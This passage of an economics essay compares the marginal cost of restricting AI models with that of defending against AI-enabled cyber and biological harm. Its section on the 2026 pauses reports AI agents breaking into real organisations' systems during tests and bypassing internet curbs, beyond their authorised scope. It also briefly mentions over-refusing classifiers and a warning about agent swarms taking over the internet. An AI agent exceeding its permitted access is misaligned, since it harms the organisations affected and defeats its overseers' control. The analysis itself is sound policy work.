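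When a release is delayed, society loses the difference between what people would gain from the new model and what they gain from the best existing one. Part of that difference can be a lower price. In early 2023, OpenAI charged $120 for every million tokens GPT-4 produced, and Puri notes that the later GPT-4.1 was about as good on many tests at roughly a fifteenth of the price. For a firm that generated 100 million tokens a month, each month of delay to the cheaper model would have meant about $11,200 in lost savings.

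The total for society is much harder to estimate. The earlier example of software flaws assumed that each month of delay costs $1.5 billion. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Divided among 700 million people, $1.5 billion is a little over $2 each per month of delay. That seems plausible for a modest improvement, but it leaves out businesses, and a major medical advance could be worth far more. Researchers could survey users on what they would pay to get a new model a month sooner, although people who had never used it would struggle to answer.

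### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

Pausing training can cost more than delaying a finished model. Suppose a new model arrives every year, and each is worth $1 billion a month more than its predecessor. Holding back one finished model for a month while training continues on the next costs $1 billion once. Pausing training for a month delays the next model and every later one by a month, so it costs $1 billion a year until the developer catches up.

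OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one late stage of training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

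In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

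If the firms weighed the costs, each expected pausing to cost it less than carrying on, after counting possible lawsuits, new regulation and lost trust. That sets an upper limit on the expected cost of the pause, but nobody outside the firms knows what the limit was. A two-week pause affecting $100 million of computing might cost nearly that much if the chips stood idle, but only $20 million if the firm moved four-fifths of them to equally valuable work. The cost would be lower if the firm made up the lost time later, and higher if it permanently lost customers to a rival.

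The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is no easier to estimate, because outsiders don't know how much better it was than the model customers already had, or how much of its value a later release will recover. They also don't know what harm it would have done. The firms' decisions are a poor guide to what a compulsory pause would cost at another time, because the firms chose to pause after serious incidents, when the benefits of pausing probably looked unusually large.

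### Limits on computing

Governments could instead limit the computing that developers use. The cost depends on where they set the limit. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold doesn't prohibit anything, but it shows how selective a high limit would be. Training the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about a 300th of that computing.

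A limit low enough to stop ordinary crime would affect far more people, since Puri's simulated scams and disinformation campaigns took less computing than common legitimate uses. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, could run any of the campaigns. Even spam detection took more computing than the phishing, so a limit that stopped the phishing would also stop some of the filters that catch it.

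Puri measured the computing these activities need, not the value society would lose without them or the harm a limit would avoid. He also acknowledges that the models he used, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, may not yet be good enough to carry out every campaign. Still, the marginal cost of restriction fairly clearly rises as limits tighten. A limit on the largest training runs directly affects a few companies, while one strict enough to reach ordinary criminals would affect nearly every business that uses AI.

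### How the curve moves over time

As a capability gets cheaper to reproduce, a government has to restrict more developers to get the same delay. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train and five developers can afford it. Each year, the cost halves and the number of developers who can afford it doubles. Each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying with a restriction for the year, and any developer that doesn't comply makes the capability available to everyone.

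| Year | Training cost | Developers to restrict | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | 5 | 77% |
| 1 | $500m | 10 | 60% |
| 2 | $250m | 20 | 36% |
| 3 | $125m | 40 | 13% |

If monitoring costs $10 million per developer, a year of restriction costs $50 million at first and $400 million three years later. The later restriction is also much less likely to work, so the cost per year of delay actually achieved rises nearly fiftyfold, from $65 million to $3.1 billion. These figures leave out the benefits that users forgo, which would probably also grow as more developers found uses for the capability.

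Cheaper safeguards lower the marginal cost of restriction, as Anthropic's classifiers show. But a safeguard on one model avoids less harm once attackers can use another. Suppose the newer classifiers cost $15 million a year and avoid $100 million of harm while only one company has the capability. If an unguarded open-weight model then appears and 90% of attackers switch to it, the classifiers avoid only $10 million. Their cost per dollar of harm avoided rises from $0.15 to $1.50, even though they work as well as before. The marginal cost of avoiding harm can therefore rise even as safeguards become cheaper to run.

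Some restrictions also take years to put in place, so working through the curve from cheapest to most expensive can be a mistake. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte illustrate this with two ways of cutting emissions. One costs $30 a tonne and takes 25 years to reach its full potential. The other costs $60 a tonne, can cut emissions by more than twice as much, and takes 70 years. If the target limits total emissions between 2000 and 2050, the best plan is to start the expensive option in 2023, four years before the cheap one reaches its full potential. If the target is for emissions in a particular year instead, starting the expensive option first can even be best.

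A government that may eventually need to verify how large data centres use their chips has a similar reason to start work before output classifiers stop being enough. However, while insulating a building will still save emissions in 30 years, a control on data centres that takes five years to build achieves little against a capability that runs on a laptop by then. The analyst therefore needs to estimate each measure's potential on the date it will be ready, rather than today.

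### The developer's cost and society's cost

The restrictions that are expensive for a developer may differ from those that are expensive for society. Suppose a customer values a new AI model at $100 and pays $20 for it, and the developer spends $5 on computing to serve her. She values a rival's new model at $90 and the developer's older model at $60, and both have the same price and computing cost as the first model.

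| Restriction | Developer | Rival | Customer | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer delays, and the customer buys the rival's new model | −$15 | +$15 | −$10 | −$10 |
| All developers delay, and the customer keeps the older model | $0 | $0 | −$40 | −$40 |
| The developer blocks her use, and she has no alternative | −$15 | $0 | −$80 | −$95 |

A delay by one developer costs that developer more than it costs society, because the sale goes to its rival. But if criminals can switch to the rival as easily as the customer can, the delay prevents little harm. In this example, a joint delay costs the developers nothing, while the customer loses four times as much as when only one delays. Developers may therefore support a rule that binds all of them whether or not its benefits exceed its costs to users.

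The same split affects safeguards that a developer chooses alone. The developer pays for the computing a classifier uses, so it has a strong reason to reduce that cost, but the user bears most of the loss when the classifier wrongly refuses a request. A developer that would take the blame for any misuse may therefore refuse too many legitimate requests. If it would bear none of the harm from misuse, it may not pay for a good classifier at all.

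## Estimating the marginal cost of defence

The marginal cost curve for defence is harder to estimate than the curve for restriction, because thousands of organisations each pay for part of the defence and most defences have several steps that must all work. In cyber defence, AI has made the first step very cheap, but the later steps cost more and there is less evidence about them. For biological defence, researchers have estimated what whole programmes would cost but know less about how much harm those programmes would prevent.

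### Finding, repairing and installing

To protect a hospital from a software flaw, somebody has to find the flaw, somebody has to write a patch, and the hospital has to install it.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested how far AI can automate the first two steps. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Without human help, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average time to produce a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost at about $152 per task, where a task was a piece of software to examine rather than a single flaw.

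Finding flaws was still cheap in 2026, even in a harder target. In April, Anthropic reported that about a thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or roughly $500 per finding. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

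The later steps have not sped up to match, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers showed. Installing patches is also slow. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

Some of that delay is sensible, because a bad update can do more damage than the flaw it fixes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair them by hand. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. Suppose each day without a patch costs a hospital group an expected $50,000, and an untested update has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million outage.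 Testing that removes this risk is worth $100,000, which justifies a delay of up to two days.

Suppose a flaw costs $500 to find and $5,000 to check and repair, and 10,000 organisations each spend $200 of staff time installing the patch. With these invented prices, installation costs $2 million in total, which is almost all of the spending.

| Step | Cost when each patch is installed separately | Cost when one update carries 271 patches |
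|---|---|---|
| Finding | $500 | $500 |
| Checking and repairing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Installing everywhere | $2,000,000 | $7,380 |
| Total per flaw | $2,005,500 | $12,880 |

Installation accounts for nearly all the cost when patches are released one at a time. Bundling them, as Mozilla did with 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, makes installation far cheaper, but flaws stay open while the bundle is being assembled. Even if finding flaws were free, the total cost would fall by at most 4% in either case.

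Besides money, defence is limited by how fast defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the patches. If they find 650 flaws a month and repair 100, finding another 100 protects nobody unless the new flaws are more serious than those already waiting. Repairing another 100 does help, if somebody installs the patches. The three steps are therefore complements, and the slowest one limits how quickly systems become safer. The slowest step was repair for open-source software in 2026, and it is installation for a water company running equipment it can't switch off.

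The argument that society can restrict less because AI has made defence cheaper must use the price of the whole chain of defence. In the basic model, halving that price lowered restriction from 3.64 to 2.68. If finding flaws is a tenth of the cost of defence and becomes free, restriction should fall only to 3.48.

### Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect its information. Their answer, that it should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss, has become a rule of thumb.

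Let X be the loss a firm expects from breaches if it spends nothing extra. Spending z reduces the chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. The rule is easiest to derive when every halving of that chance costs the same amount. The firm then minimises

z + X·e^(−kz)

where k measures how productive the spending is. At the best level, another dollar saves one dollar of expected loss, which gives z = ln(kX)/k. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(kX)/(kX). The share is highest when kX equals e, about 2.718, and at that point it is 1/e, or 36.8%.

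The table applies this formula to a hospital that expects to lose $1 million a year.

| Cost of halving the chance of a breach | Best yearly spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $600,000 | $125,000 | $866,000 |
| $255,000 | $368,000 | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $279,000 | $144,000 |
| $10,000 | $61,000 | $14,000 |

The 37% figure is a maximum, and most firms should spend less. As security gets cheaper, the best amount to spend first rises and then falls, while the expected loss keeps falling. A government therefore can't use hospitals' security budgets to judge how well they are defended.

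The ceiling also depends on the shape of the returns curve. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of curves and conjectured that it might hold more widely. Jan Willemson's *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) disproved the conjecture with an example in which a firm should spend up to half its expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, the share can approach 100%. This can happen when security comes in large indivisible pieces. A backup system that costs $900,000 and prevents the whole $1 million loss is worth buying, but half of the system may be worth nothing.

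For AI policy, a larger problem is that the firm counts only its own losses. If a breach that costs the hospital $1 million costs patients and other organisations another $3 million, the spending ceiling for society is about 37% of $4 million, or $1.47 million. The hospital would never choose to spend that much to avoid a $1 million loss. Gordon and Loeb also hold the attackers' behaviour fixed, so the formula leaves out deterrence and the displacement of attacks to other targets.

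### What biological defence costs

Screening DNA orders is probably the cheapest biological defence. Suppliers compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms. Free software can do this, so the main cost is having an expert review suspicious orders. In a hypothetical case where suppliers receive a million orders a year, flag 1% of them and spend $100 on each review, the whole industry would spend $1 million a year.

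The effect of screening DNA orders depends on how many suppliers take part and how well they screen. In a test that researchers at MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Suppliers need to install updated software to catch more of these redesigned sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that the updated software caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

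Screening has increasing returns, rather than the diminishing returns that Gordon and Loeb assume. Suppose an attacker tries five suppliers at random, and a supplier that screens always refuses. If half of suppliers screen, the chance that all five refuse is only 3%. It rises to 59% at 90% coverage and 95% at 99% coverage. Each percentage point of coverage therefore adds about 1.4 points to that chance between 50% and 90% coverage, but about 4 points between 90% and 99%. Signing up the last few suppliers adds the most protection, but a voluntary scheme is likely to miss them.

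Surveillance costs far more. Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023), in *Threat Net*, proposed sequencing the genetic material in samples from emergency-department patients at hospitals covering 30% of the American population. They put the cost at $400 million to $800 million a year. In their simulation, the network had a 95% chance of detecting a new virus resembling SARS-CoV-2 by the time 79 people in the country had been infected.

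Suppose doctors would otherwise notice the outbreak at 5,000 infections, and infections double every four days. The network then gives about 24 days of extra warning. Like other early warning, it complements the measures that rely on that extra time. The network would be less useful against an attacker who released a pathogen in many cities at once.

Protective equipment can work against a pathogen that nobody has seen before. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts the amount of airborne contaminants the wearer inhales by 90%. Assuming a reusable respirator costs $30 and lasts ten years in storage, a stockpile for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year, before storage and replacement filters. Nobody has tested whether 50 million people would wear respirators correctly for weeks, or how much of the economy they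 could keep running.

Fast vaccine production is the most expensive of the four, and economists have studied it most closely. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates that spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards would let the world make enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months. The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised about 11 months after scientists identified the virus. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimates that having vaccines ready in 100 days would have averted 8.3 million deaths, or 11 million with more investment in manufacturing and health systems.

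Glennerster and colleagues estimate that their programme would have a net gain of more than $400 billion, without counting any additional danger from AI. The programme therefore has a negative net cost, as home insulation does in some climate cost curves, and belongs at the start of a marginal cost curve for reducing AI harm. Jackson makes a similar point about biosecurity, which would help against natural disease even if AI never contributed to an outbreak. If a surveillance network costs $600 million a year and is worth $500 million a year against natural outbreaks, only $100 million should count as the cost of defence against AI. But governments have not funded many of these measures, despite their estimated benefits.

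Cyber and biological defence are difficult to put on the same curve. Cyberattacks happen every day, so a hospital can learn within a year or two whether a measure works. Most of the cost of biological defence comes before an attack that may never happen, and its estimated benefits rest largely on simulations of one past pandemic. I trust the order of the measures within each field much more than any ranking that combines the two.

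### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis estimates how likely a loss would have to be for a measure to repay its cost, which is useful when nobody knows the actual likelihood. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied it to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, published by RAND in October 2025. RAND describes the report as a study of what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies, and described possible AI incidents that would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more.

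The basic calculation is short:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of the loss avoided × size of the loss)

The CrowdStrike outage can illustrate the calculation, although a faulty update caused it, not AI. If a response programme costs $100 million a year and would avoid half of the $5 billion American loss from such an outage, the break-even probability is 0.1/(0.5 × 5), or 4% a year. The programme is worth having if the country can expect an outage of that size at least once every 25 years.

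That threshold changes if society has already funded another measure. If a prevention programme has halved the chance of an outage, the response programme breaks even only if the chance without prevention was at least 8%. Break-even analysis therefore has the same weakness as a cost curve that assesses each measure alone.

The method is most useful for spending whose benefits are very uncertain, such as research. Suppose a government considers spending $1 billion a year for ten years on research into AI safety and defence. The table shows how often a loss would have to occur for each year's spending to pay for itself, ignoring any benefits after the programme ends.

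| Size of the loss | If research avoids 10% of it | If research avoids 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn | Twice a year | Once every 2.5 years |
| $13bn | Once every 1.3 years | Once every 6.5 years |
| $300bn | Once every 30 years | Once every 150 years |
| $10tn | Once every 1,000 years | Once every 5,000 years |

Unless incidents on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage become common, the case for the programme depends on the larger losses, and people disagree about whether those are realistic. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". With the third row, they can argue about a specific probability.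 If the research would avoid a tenth of a $300 billion loss, the programme is worth its cost when the yearly chance of that loss is above 3.3%.

Break-even analysis is little help when the loss is extreme. If each life is valued at $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A programme that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk would break even if the yearly probability of extinction were one in eight million. Almost any programme that works at all would pass that test, so it can't be used to separate good programmes from poor ones. The debate has to be about whether the programme would really remove a tenth of the risk.

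### Missing measurements

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. The lack of testing is the bigger problem for estimating a marginal cost curve, because without tests nobody can say how much harm another dollar would avoid. Uneven defence may only mean that some places have cheap improvements left to make.

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, published in 2025, proposes measuring a country's preparedness with indicators of vulnerability, of the capacity to cope when something goes wrong, and of the capacity to adapt over time. These could help a government find its weakest points, but they aren't measured in money, so they don't show whether an improvement is worth its cost. Suppose a country raises the share of its 1,000 hospitals with well-tested backups from 40% to 60%, at a cost of $0.5 million a year for each additional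 hospital, or $100 million a year in total. If each hospital has a 5% yearly chance of a $15 million loss and backups halve the loss, the improvement saves only $75 million a year. If the chance is 10%, it saves $150 million a year, even though the indicator is 60% in both cases.

A government could learn more by introducing a defence in stages. It could help a randomly chosen half of its hospitals install patches faster, help the other half a year later, and compare break-ins between the two groups during that year. This would work for common attacks, but not for catastrophes.

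Analysts may not even have a list of the possible catastrophes that need probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the central difficulty and argue that people make it worse by inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose that some people develop and refine catastrophic scenarios and that underwriters then estimate their cost. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

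Those prices would still be judgements. But if ten underwriters priced the same scenario separately, a government would know how much their prices differed. If the break-even results for all ten prices favoured the same measure, the government could adopt it without deciding which price was right.

### Joining the two curves

A government that had estimates for both restriction and defence could put them into a single list. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. An AI model would cause $200 million of cyber harm and $100 million of biological harm a year. Three of the available measures are restrictions:

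- Vetting customers costs $20 million and halves cyber harm.
- An output classifier costs $15 million and halves biological harm.
- A delayed release costs $55 million and halves both.

The other three are defences:

- DNA screening costs $5 million and cuts biological harm by 30%.
- Faster installation of patches costs $30 million and cuts cyber harm by 60%.
- A stockpile of respirators costs $25 million and cuts biological harm by 40%.

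Each measure removes a given percentage of the harm that the others leave. As with the curve for restriction, the government buys the measure that avoids the most harm per dollar, recalculates the value of the rest, and stops when none of them repays its cost. The table shows the harm avoided per dollar at each stage.

| Measure | At the start | After screening | After vetting | After the classifier | After faster installation |
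|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | $6.00 | Bought | | | |
| Vetting | $5.00 | $5.00 | Bought | | |
| Faster installation | $4.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | Bought |
| Classifier | $3.33 | $2.33 | $2.33 | Bought | |
| Delay | $2.73 | $2.45 | $1.55 | $1.23 | $0.68 |
| Respirators | $1.60 | $1.12 | $1.12 | $0.56 | $0.56 |

The government buys a defence, then two restrictions, then another defence. It spends $70 million and leaves $75 million of harm, for a total cost of $145 million. The delay's return falls from $2.73 to $0.68 per dollar because the restrictions and defences have reduced the harm it could avoid.

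Buying one measure at a time can again miss complements. Suppose a delay gives hospitals time to prepare, so that the delay and faster installation together cut cyber harm by 90%. After the government has bought the four measures in the table, adding the delay would cost $55 million and avoid $52.5 million of harm, so the government would still stop there. But replacing vetting with the delay would lower the total cost to $132.5 million.

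The list also goes out of date. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs give more actors an incentive to acquire an AI capability. As the capability gets cheaper in the example, vetting will avoid less cyber harm and faster installation will avoid more.

With the other figures at their original values, an error about a defence can change the best level of restriction. Faster installation might cut cyber harm by 20% instead of 60%, perhaps because hospitals receive the patches sooner but are too short of staff to install them. It would then avoid only 67 cents of harm per dollar once vetting is in place, so the government shouldn't buy it. With more cyber harm left over, the delay would return $1.23 per dollar and become worthwhile. The best plan would then consist of screening, vetting, the classifier and the delay, at a total cost of $162.5 million.

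| What the government believes about faster installation | True effect 60% | True effect 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts cyber harm by 60%, so the government buys it | $145m | $185m |
| It cuts cyber harm by 20%, so the government delays release | $162.5m | $162.5m |

Faster installation is the less costly plan if it cuts cyber harm by more than 42.5%. A government that is sure which side of 42.5% the true figure is on doesn't need a better estimate. One that thinks 20% and 60% are equally likely should choose the delay, because its total cost is $162.5 million, against an average of $165 million for faster installation. If the government could learn the true figure before choosing, its average cost would fall to $153.75 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $8.75 million, more than it spends on DNA screening, for a hospital trial that would reveal the figure in time.
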